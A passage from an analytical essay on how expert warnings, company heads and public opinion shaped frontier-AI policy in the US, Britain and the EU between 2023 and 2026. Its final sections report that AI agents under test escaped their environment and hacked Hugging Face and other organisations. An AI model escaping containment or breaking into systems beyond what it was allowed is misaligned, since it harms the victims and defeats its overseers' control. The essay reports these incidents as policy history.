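where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values in the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

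Neither the companies' commitments nor the order mentions the two public warnings, but the order shares some of their content. It defines a dual-use foundation model partly by three dangers: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last was a central worry of the researchers behind both warnings, and the 2022 Blueprint did not include it. The pause letter's longer-term requests included tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarking synthetic content. The order includes versions of both.

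The resemblance does not show that the White House based the order on the letter. For years, specialists had discussed monitoring computing power, and both texts could be based on their work. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped to draft the order's reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. If that report is right, the reporting requirements fit Kingdon's account closely, because specialists had a workable proposal ready when the issue gained political attention.

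Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave other reasons for the president's interest. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, had heard cloned voices, and had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed told this story to reporters at the launch of a policy, so it should carry little weight on its own. It does suggest that Biden was influenced partly by his own contact with the technology and by popular culture, and no similar account from the White House credits either public warning.

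### Britain: the meeting on 24 May

In March 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and mentioned existential risk only briefly, describing it as high in impact but low in probability. Seven months later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and announced an AI Safety Institute.

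Sunak traces the change to one meeting. In Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment* (2026), an episode of a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, he recalls that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to Downing Street together. They told him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that its risks would arrive during his time in office. The next day he told his team that they had to act and that world leaders needed a dedicated forum. He gave a similar account for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The joint statement from the meeting, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), dates it to 24 May and lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

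Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave a different account in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They said the talk began with economic opportunities, and that Sunak himself surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This sounds like the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or the two sources may have merged two memories.

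Sunak's memory is also imperfect. He thinks the three had appeared together once before, at a congressional hearing, but Altman was the only one of them at the Senate hearing that month. Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, which gives him some reason to remember the companies' role favorably.

If TIME's version is right, somebody had alerted Sunak before the three men arrived, and the two obvious candidates are Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* in April, warning of a race towards "God-like AI". Clifford, an entrepreneur with several government roles, was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and, according to TIME, helped to design the government's AI taskforce that spring. The government created the taskforce in April, as Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce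 to become an institute* records, and gave it an initial £100 million. Its purpose at first was largely to build up Britain's own AI capability, but its emphasis moved towards safety after Hogarth became its chair in June.

The extinction statement was made public too late to cause the decisions to create the taskforce and hold a summit. The taskforce was a month old when the company heads visited Downing Street, and by Sunak's account he decided on a summit the next day, 25 May. But the statement demonstrably affected how he presented those decisions. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" over the statement when he announced the summit in June. In his October speech, Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the danger. The pause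 letter had less influence. Hogarth's essay made a similar case for slowing down, but Sunak did not mention a pause in the speech, and his government never attempted one.

There is also little sign that Sunak was responding to voters. He told his audience that extinction was not something to lose sleep over, and that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that he would have been pleased that television news about the summit featured driverless cars and possible cancer cures instead of human obsolescence. He has since said in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for Elliott, that he wishes he had spoken to the country more about the changes AI would bring. The evidence suggests that elites shaped policy by making their case in person, and that public alarm helped support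 decisions a few people had already made.

### Bletchley and the G7

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sunak chose to invite China. In the podcast interview, he says that leaving it out would have been easier, and that he first discussed the question with Biden and senior American officials.

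Leading companies also agreed to let government institutes test new models before release, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the agreement light on detail. Meyer (2023) titled his article on the declaration *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more positive in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, where he said the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. The summit set a pattern for other governments. The United States announced its own safety institute during the event, and in May 2024 several other countries and the EU pledged to set up theirs.

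The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, developed its own voluntary rules. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan on 20 May 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement and Sunak's meeting. They asked their ministers to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), including its effects on copyright, transparency and disinformation. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, they published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The initial topics suggest that the leaders were reacting more to ChatGPT and similar products than to fear of extinction, although the final code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

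### The EU: four versions of one law

The EU's AI Act allows a more exact test, because there are versions of it from before and after the surge. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each adopted their own version, and negotiators for all three institutions then agreed on a compromise.

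| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None of their own. Duties depended on a system's intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, if customers might put the system to a high-risk use. The Commission would settle the details later. A provider could avoid them by ruling out such uses. |
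| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties for all "foundation models": assess and reduce risks, check training data, keep documentation and register the model. Generative models also needed a summary of copyrighted training data. |
| December 2023 | Compromise | Documentation and copyright duties for most models. Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, also needed safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. |

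General-purpose AI was already on the EU's agenda when ChatGPT came out. Council drafts had dealt with it since late 2021, and national ambassadors had approved the text of the December 2022 position in November. But that text treated a general-purpose system mainly as a possible component of something else. Its developer had duties only because a customer might use it for a purpose such as screening job applicants. By June 2023 the Parliament wanted the developer to be responsible for the model itself, whatever its use.

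The pause letter played a part in this debate. On 17 April, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied to it with an open letter. They found some of its statements alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules tailored to foundation models and called for a summit of world leaders on AI. Legislators rarely name a public letter while drafting a law on its subject. Even so, the letter cannot be the origin of the Parliament's rules. Euractiv, a news site that covers the EU, had reported in mid-March that the Parliament's lead negotiators were circulating draft duties for general-purpose AI. The letter appeared about two weeks later, so at most it could have strengthened those duties or made them easier to pass.

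The extinction statement came out two weeks before the Parliament's vote, when the text was nearly finished. It influenced the rhetoric of the next stage. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted it in her annual address to the Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI risk. By October negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

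In November France, Germany and Italy tried to remove these duties. In a joint paper they argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and leave models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who advised Mistral, had become a prominent critic of the proposed rules. The Parliament refused to drop binding duties. The talks ended on 8 December after more than 36 hours over three days. The duties stayed in the law, but the three governments won lighter ones for smaller and open models and a large role for codes of practice.

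Fear of catastrophic risk is a good explanation for the EU AI Act's tier of systemic-risk models, which neither the Council nor the Parliament had in its own version. The final Act's explanation of systemic risk mentions dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including weapons development, loss of human control and models that replicate themselves. The phrase probably refers to the work at Bletchley and in the G7. The threshold for the tier also came less than six weeks after the US executive order and, like the order's, was based on training compute, but it was ten times lower.

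But the tier also suited opponents of regulation, because its high threshold spared most European developers, including Mistral, whose models were then well below it. Negotiators who cared only about industrial policy might therefore have wanted the same threshold. The risk debate better explains why developers above the threshold have to test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, since those requirements would not help a European start-up.

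### ChatGPT alone, or plans already made

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the warnings made a difference. One version of this view is that ChatGPT drove the change, because hundreds of millions of people, including ministers and legislators, could see for themselves what the technology did, and that the letters were only another reaction to it. The timing partly supports this. Harris's meeting with the companies, the Senate hearing, the launch of the Hiroshima process and the Parliament's draft duties all came before the extinction statement. The two letters also had no visible part in China's binding rules for generative AI services, which came into force in August 2023.

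ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for the content of the policies. A chatbot that wrote essays and invented facts gave governments good reason to worry about cheating, copyright, disinformation and jobs. It did not directly suggest a rule for models several times larger than any in existence, or an institute staffed to test whether models could help people make biological weapons. Those ideas came from a fairly small group of researchers, company leaders and funders, many of whom signed one or both warnings. They had held these ideas for years. ChatGPT led officials to listen to them, but without their arguments officials would probably have written different policies.

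This still doesn't show that the public warnings were necessary, because the same people also made their case in private. In Britain, they did so before the warnings were published. In the United States, the best evidence of influence concerns help with drafting. Only lawmakers in the European Parliament put on record that a public letter had affected their thinking, and they had already started writing the rules. A cautious estimate is that the two documents sped up a process already under way and gave politicians a respectable authority to quote on a subject that might otherwise have sounded like science fiction.

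The other sceptical argument, that governments were only carrying out old plans, is partly right. It holds for much of the American order, the NIST framework and the EU's decision to have an AI law at all. It does not hold for the British institute, which is not in the March 2023 white paper, or for the American and EU compute thresholds. Earlier work still largely determined which instrument each government had ready when concern rose.

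### How far up the ladder each case got

Britain combined a voluntary pledge with a new institute and did not attempt a statute. Sunak said in October 2023 that the answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The institute therefore had no legal powers over the companies. According to TIME, the government asked for the weights of the companies' models, which the companies considered out of the question. Officials dropped the request when it became clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface. They decided it was more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access to the models. By 2026 the institute had about 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, The New York Times reports, but it still had no regulatory power and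 was not told how the models were trained.

The American response led to an executive order and went slightly further in that the order's reporting requirement was legally binding. The requirement rested on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, although many Republicans disputed that the Act could support it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Insight Forums produced only evidence and recommendations.

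Only the EU passed a statute. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Under its timetable, the Commission could fine the developers of these models from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU got further than the others because it already had a binding bill two years into the legislative process when concern peaked, not because its public was more alarmed or its experts more persuasive. People who wanted rules for the most capable models only had to add a chapter to that bill.

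## Expert and industry opinion against public opinion

In Britain in 2023, a handful of company leaders and advisers seem to have done more to change policy than voters did. The elite-driven thesis is a similar claim about AI policy in general. It holds that scientists, companies and funders noticed the risks before the public, had access to officials, and supplied the proposals that officials adopted, and that government sided with these elites when the public wanted something different. This last part is essential to the thesis, because a minister who follows expert advice that most voters agree with is not overriding them.

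### Early concern and access to Congress

Experts worried about the most capable models before the public did. They may not have been the first to worry about other harms, since a person who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online doesn't need an expert to tell her it's a problem. Being early is also weak evidence of influence, because experts can warn about a problem for decades without anyone in government taking it up.

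Experts have more influence when officials feel unable to judge an issue for themselves, because those officials are likely to rely on whoever is available to explain it. In the surveys of local US officials by Hatz and colleagues, 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and only 30 per cent felt adequately informed.

In Congress, the people available for this are increasingly from industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Their affiliations changed as follows:

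| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although "other", which includes civil society and non-profit organisations, is one percentage point larger. Academics' share of witnesses fell, but their number did not. Fifteen per cent of 102 witnesses is about 15 people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017.

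The timing of industry's rise fits the elite-driven thesis less well than the overall trend. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, when public concern surged, industry's share of witnesses hardly changed, while academia's rose from 19 to 25 per cent. Industry's ten-point gain came in 2025, after Republicans won the Senate and the presidency. The majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, so the change may have more to do with the 2024 elections than with companies taking over a debate that the public had started.

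### Lobbyists and funded advisers

Much access to government happens outside hearings. Organisations that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports on their spending. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles these reports, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Older technology companies spend far more. Meta reported over $24 million in 2024.

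These totals are hard to interpret. A company reports one sum for all its lobbying, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's $24 million was spent on AI. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on but do not have to state its position on them. The totals also exclude what AI donors spend on elections. Companies often lobby because legislators are already considering a bill, so if public concern led to the bill, it also led to some of the lobbying.

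Philanthropists have also paid for access through fellowships. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Few congressional offices have their own AI specialists, so a fellow who understands the technology may brief the legislator and comment on drafts. The fellowships and RAND's reported help on Biden's executive order are some of the best evidence that elites supplied the proposals.

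However, placing fellows in the right offices did not produce a statute on frontier AI in the Congress where the first of them worked. Altman's request for a licensing agency also failed, despite his access to Congress. Elites also disagree with one another. A foundation worried about catastrophe and a company worried about compliance costs may both have access to the same senator, and if the senator does nothing, the company gets what it wanted and the foundation does not. The claim that elites got what they wanted can therefore fit almost any outcome unless the person making it specifies beforehand which elites and what they wanted.

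### Gilens and Page and their critics

The best-known evidence that American government sides with elites against the public comes from a dataset that has nothing to do with AI. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in policy. He then checked whether the change happened within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page took people at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens and people at the 90th to represent economic elites. They also included the positions of 43 interest groups. In simplified form, their model is

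Policy = a + b₁·Average + b₂·Affluent + b₃·Groups + error

Gilens and Page coded policy as 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not. They entered each income group's support as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share in favour. When they tested each influence separately, all three predicted policy, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three into one model, which estimates the effect of each with the other two held constant, the coefficients were 0.03, 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence.

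Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so the model can separate their influence only by using fairly small differences in their preferences. The correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey errors that affect both groups. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, ran simulations in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the regression still put it near zero in more than 20 per cent of them. This is weak evidence against the original result, because he kept only about 5 per cent of the datasets he generated, and his filter favoured those in which average citizens had an unusually weak link to policy. Without the filter, and without another step that shrank the coefficients, the figure falls below 1 per cent.

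Using simple counts instead of a regression, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle 87 times (47 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

But win rates are a poor measure of influence. Most proposals fail whoever supports them, so a group can "win" just by opposing change. It is more useful to compare how often proposals passed with different supporters. Bashir gives the rate for proposals that neither group favoured, Branham and colleagues give the rates for proposals that divided them, and the last rate follows from the total of 588 changes:

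| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | just under 40% |

Compared with proposals that neither group liked, those supported only by the affluent passed 14 percentage points more often, and those supported only by middle-income people passed 3 points more often. The two groups disagreed on few proposals, so some of this gap may be due to chance. Still, it supports Gilens and Page more than the near-even win rates suggest. The gap also matters for AI because most of the United States has few binding rules on developers, so people who want such rules need a law to pass, while their opponents only have to block it.

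The most recent criticism concerns another of Gilens's methods, which was to look only at proposals where support differed between income groups by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the whole. Among the proposals that the affluent favor more than the poor do, those with more support from the poor are more likely to be adopted, and the same is true among the proposals that the poor favor more. But the proposals that the affluent favor more pass more often overall, and by definition they have relatively little support among the poor, so combining the two sets makes support from the poor look irrelevant.

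Enns argues that income groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whether the groups have equal influence. When he treats the public as one group, its support predicts policy with a coefficient of 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business is within the margin of error.

*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens's reply to an earlier article by Enns, centers on the difference between influence and congruence. Average citizens can get policies they like because more powerful people happen to want the same ones. This objection is fair, and it matters a lot for AI. If company heads and voters both want safety testing and a testing law passes, one cannot tell from a poll showing public support whose support mattered.

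The dataset also includes few of the people the elite-driven thesis is about. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. The founder of an AI company has much more money and better access to policymakers. The coefficients for interest groups are therefore a better guide to AI policy than those for the affluent. They suggest that organised interests matter a great deal, but they don't show that public opinion doesn't matter.

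### The appeals of 2026

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such research. The letter's signatories, who numbered 1,171 at one count and 1,293 at a later one, included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

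In their open letter, frontier lab employees made a modest request. They asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, but not to slow it now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction. This wording let people with quite different views of the danger sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The wording also makes the letter's influence harder to trace, because a government could meet part of the request by funding research it already wanted.

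The letter came when officials had several other reasons to act. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that this had already prompted fresh calls for curbs on AI. Altman and Hassabis had recently called for an international watchdog, and Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work. The public was also alarmed. An official who acted in August could have been responding to the hack, the letter, the company heads, worried voters or all of them.

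Some official activity that week clearly began before the letter. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that Altman was in Washington and due to meet senior White House officials. But the meetings coincided with a 1 August deadline under an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed in June. The letter cannot have caused the order, and there is no sign that it caused the meetings. The signatories themselves described their request as building on "work already underway" to monitor the release of frontier models.

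The content of later measures is better evidence of the letter's influence than their timing. The hack alone gave officials reasons to demand stronger containment, security tests and prompt incident reports, but no direct reason to create an international system for measuring and limiting the speed of automated AI research. If the US government set up such a programme and officials cited the letter, the case for influence would be strong. A general promise to cooperate on AI safety would be much weaker evidence, since Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic had all asked for something similar before the letter appeared.

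Amodei returned to the subject in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its influence is even harder to isolate. By then the letter had already publicized the idea of pacing, and officials had had two months to respond to the hack. Amodei could also make his case to officials in private, so a policy might resemble the essay without having been influenced by its publication.

### Elites as carriers of public concern

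A defender of public influence can accept most of this and still argue that elites often carry public concern to government instead of replacing it, and that expert drafting is the ordinary way public opinion gets into law. Voters seldom write bills, so an expert, official or advocate usually has to turn a general worry into a proposal that a legislature can vote on.

Research in other fields supports this. Bashir cites Gilens's earlier finding that welfare policy reflected the preferences of poor and middle-income Americans more than other policies did, largely because of mass-membership groups. These groups were elites in that they had access to policymakers, but they had it partly because they spoke for many people. Other organised interests often have their own agenda. Enns found that interest groups' positions were quite distinct from the public's, so the groups in his data, as a whole,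 cannot have been passing on what most people wanted.

Local officials could more plausibly carry public opinion into policy, because they depend on votes and live among their voters. Their support for regulating AI rose after ChatGPT's release, when public concern was also rising. Most officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues backed fairly ordinary measures, including stricter data privacy rules (80 per cent), retraining for workers (76 per cent) and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72 per cent). Local officials can also affect state law. Hatz and colleagues cite Seattle's AI guidelines, which influenced state law in Washington. But the surveys did not ask officials whether constituents had influenced their views, and the officials may instead have been responding to the same news as the public.

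The July letter fits the carrier account less well. Its signatories had expert knowledge of automated research and asked for tools that few voters would have thought of. Public alarm may have made politicians more willing to listen, but the request came from inside the industry.

Elites can also influence the public, which would make the carrier account partly circular. If experts alarm the public and officials then respond to the public, opinion does affect policy, but the experts started the process. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a survey experiment to examine this. They showed a representative sample of Americans media messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses or the social effects of large language models. They randomly varied the messages' content and source, which makes it possible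 to separate the effect of an alarming claim from the effect of who delivers it.

Whether people respond more to the source of a message or to its content matters for the elite-driven thesis. If the source matters more, party leaders or company heads could quickly reverse public support for regulation by changing what they say. Elites have less control if people are responding to what they learn about AI. An online experiment on AI's environmental impact suggests that content matters more. Negative messages raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The source may matter more when it is a party politician, because people tend to adopt the views of their own party's leaders on polarised issues, as Hatz and colleagues note.

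## How frontier AI safety lost political support after 2023 and partly regained it

Political support for rules on frontier AI initially held up after Bletchley. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But the organisers had already dropped "safety" from the event's name and added innovation and inclusion to the programme alongside safety. France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The Indian summit took "people, planet and progress" as its themes and gave safe and trusted AI one of seven working groups.

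Over the same period, governments reversed, renamed or delayed much of what they had set up:

| Date | Official act |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, ending the reporting duty for the largest models |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order that makes American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy |
| 11 February 2025 | The United States and Britain refuse to sign the Paris summit's declaration |
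| February 2025 | The European Commission drops a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States renames its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would delay parts of the AI Act |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |

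### Less of a retreat than the names suggest

According to Stanford HAI, 60 countries endorsed the Paris declaration on inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and he criticised European regulation. The British government thought the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in severe risks.

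The new name of Britain's institute is similarly ambiguous. The institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech but kept testing models for dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks, which had been central topics at Bletchley. The American change was more hostile, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it with an attack on regulation. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic kept submitting models to the renamed centre, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump also directed the centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

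The Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, and added a ban on sexual deepfakes. The EU had planned the postponed duties before ChatGPT. It kept the duties on general-purpose models in force, which the alarm of 2023 had helped to add to the Act. The EU delayed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards they depended on were unfinished. European businesses also had less reason to fight the general-purpose duties, which fell mainly on a few large companies, most of them American.

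South Korea's parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, even as political support for frontier AI safety was declining elsewhere. The law, which took effect in January 2026, includes safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

### Why support fell

Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict a decline at about this time, and the European case fits it fairly well. Support weakened as the compliance date approached and businesses had to work out what the rules would cost them. The institutes and the general-purpose duties outlasted the alarm, as Downs said such creations usually do. But attention to AI as a whole was still growing. Mentions of it in legislatures rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024 in Stanford HAI's newer series, and American states passed a record number of AI bills in 2025. If interest declined, it was interest in catastrophic risk, which those counts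 do not measure separately. Public boredom also does not explain well why a president revoked an order on his first day in office.

A change of government is the obvious cause of the loss of political support in the United States, but it explains the loss poorly elsewhere. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. In Britain, Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it introduced no bill to create them. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and was still president of the European Commission when it proposed the Omnibus.

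There is better evidence of industry lobbying in Europe. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, and four months later it proposed a shorter delay. In the United States, the most visible case came in May 2026. The White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing new models before release. It cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed the order twelve days later, after the White House had cut the government's testing period from up to 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

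This is strong evidence that a few people with access could weaken a measure at the last minute, but it is a much weaker explanation for the decline, which was already well under way. The draft was voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing both before and after the lobbying. The industry was also divided. Reuters quotes Altman as saying that the final order struck the right balance, and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it.

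Politicians tended to cite China. Trump said he had pulled the May draft because he did not want to endanger the American lead. In March 2026, House Republican leaders called on Congress to act in order to "beat China in the global AI race", in a statement published by EIN Presswire as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*. The argument had gained force in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones.

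However, rivalry with China was just as present in 2023, when Senator Blumenthal cited it in rejecting a pause but still wanted regulation. The Trump administration also did not let the race override its other interests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Officials can defend such sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. But a government willing to let its rival buy the main input for frontier AI could presumably have tolerated a reporting rule. Competition probably made it easier to reject regulation that the administration disliked for other reasons.

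The 2023 warnings were about extinction, and by early 2025 nothing remotely like it had happened, so politicians who dropped the subject faced few consequences. This explains why support was fragile everywhere, under different governments and pressures. It doesn't explain the timing, because there had been no disaster in 2023 either, when the same governments were announcing institutes and orders. In the United States, the election seems to have determined when and how far policy moved. In the EU, the cost of compliance and fear of falling behind economically mattered more.

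### A return that began before the intrusions

Washington's attention to frontier AI safety recovered in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Prairie Public attributes the White House's change of course largely to the alarm this caused among officials.

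The order Trump signed on 2 June asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Taking part was voluntary, so the order was weaker than Biden's reporting duty, but it was a clear change for a president who had spent a year and a half removing federal oversight. The factors usually blamed for the decline in support were still present, since Trump was still president, China was still a rival, and the lobbyists had just shown their influence.

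The evidence had changed. A developer had announced a specific danger in an existing product and accepted a commercial cost to contain it, which made the claim more credible than a general warning. The danger also concerned the security of banks and government systems, for which officials already had duties and staff. Reuters reports that the Treasury consulted banks while the White House was drafting the order. As in Britain in 2023, the information seems to have reached government mainly through companies and officials, with little need for public pressure.

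In Congress, too, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Inquiries into the intrusions

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations during tests. These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the 2023 letters did, because they were sudden, had identifiable victims, and showed that worse could happen. They were still far less severe than the disasters the letters' signatories had in mind.

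On 15 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to pass legislation on AI oversight, citing recent AI incidents as "warning shots". Their letter came two months after the Hugging Face breach and followed further disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. This timing supports the finding that several events together open a policy window more readily than one. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation of the breach the week before. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes that Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax", and that the House was about to start its election recess a day early. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor.

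The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further than Congress by sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over the safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October. The subpoenas were the part of the federal response that the companies could not decline, but they only required the companies to produce documents. The FTC can punish a company that misled its customers or treated them unfairly, but it has no statute specifying how developers must contain an AI agent.

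### The White House Accord

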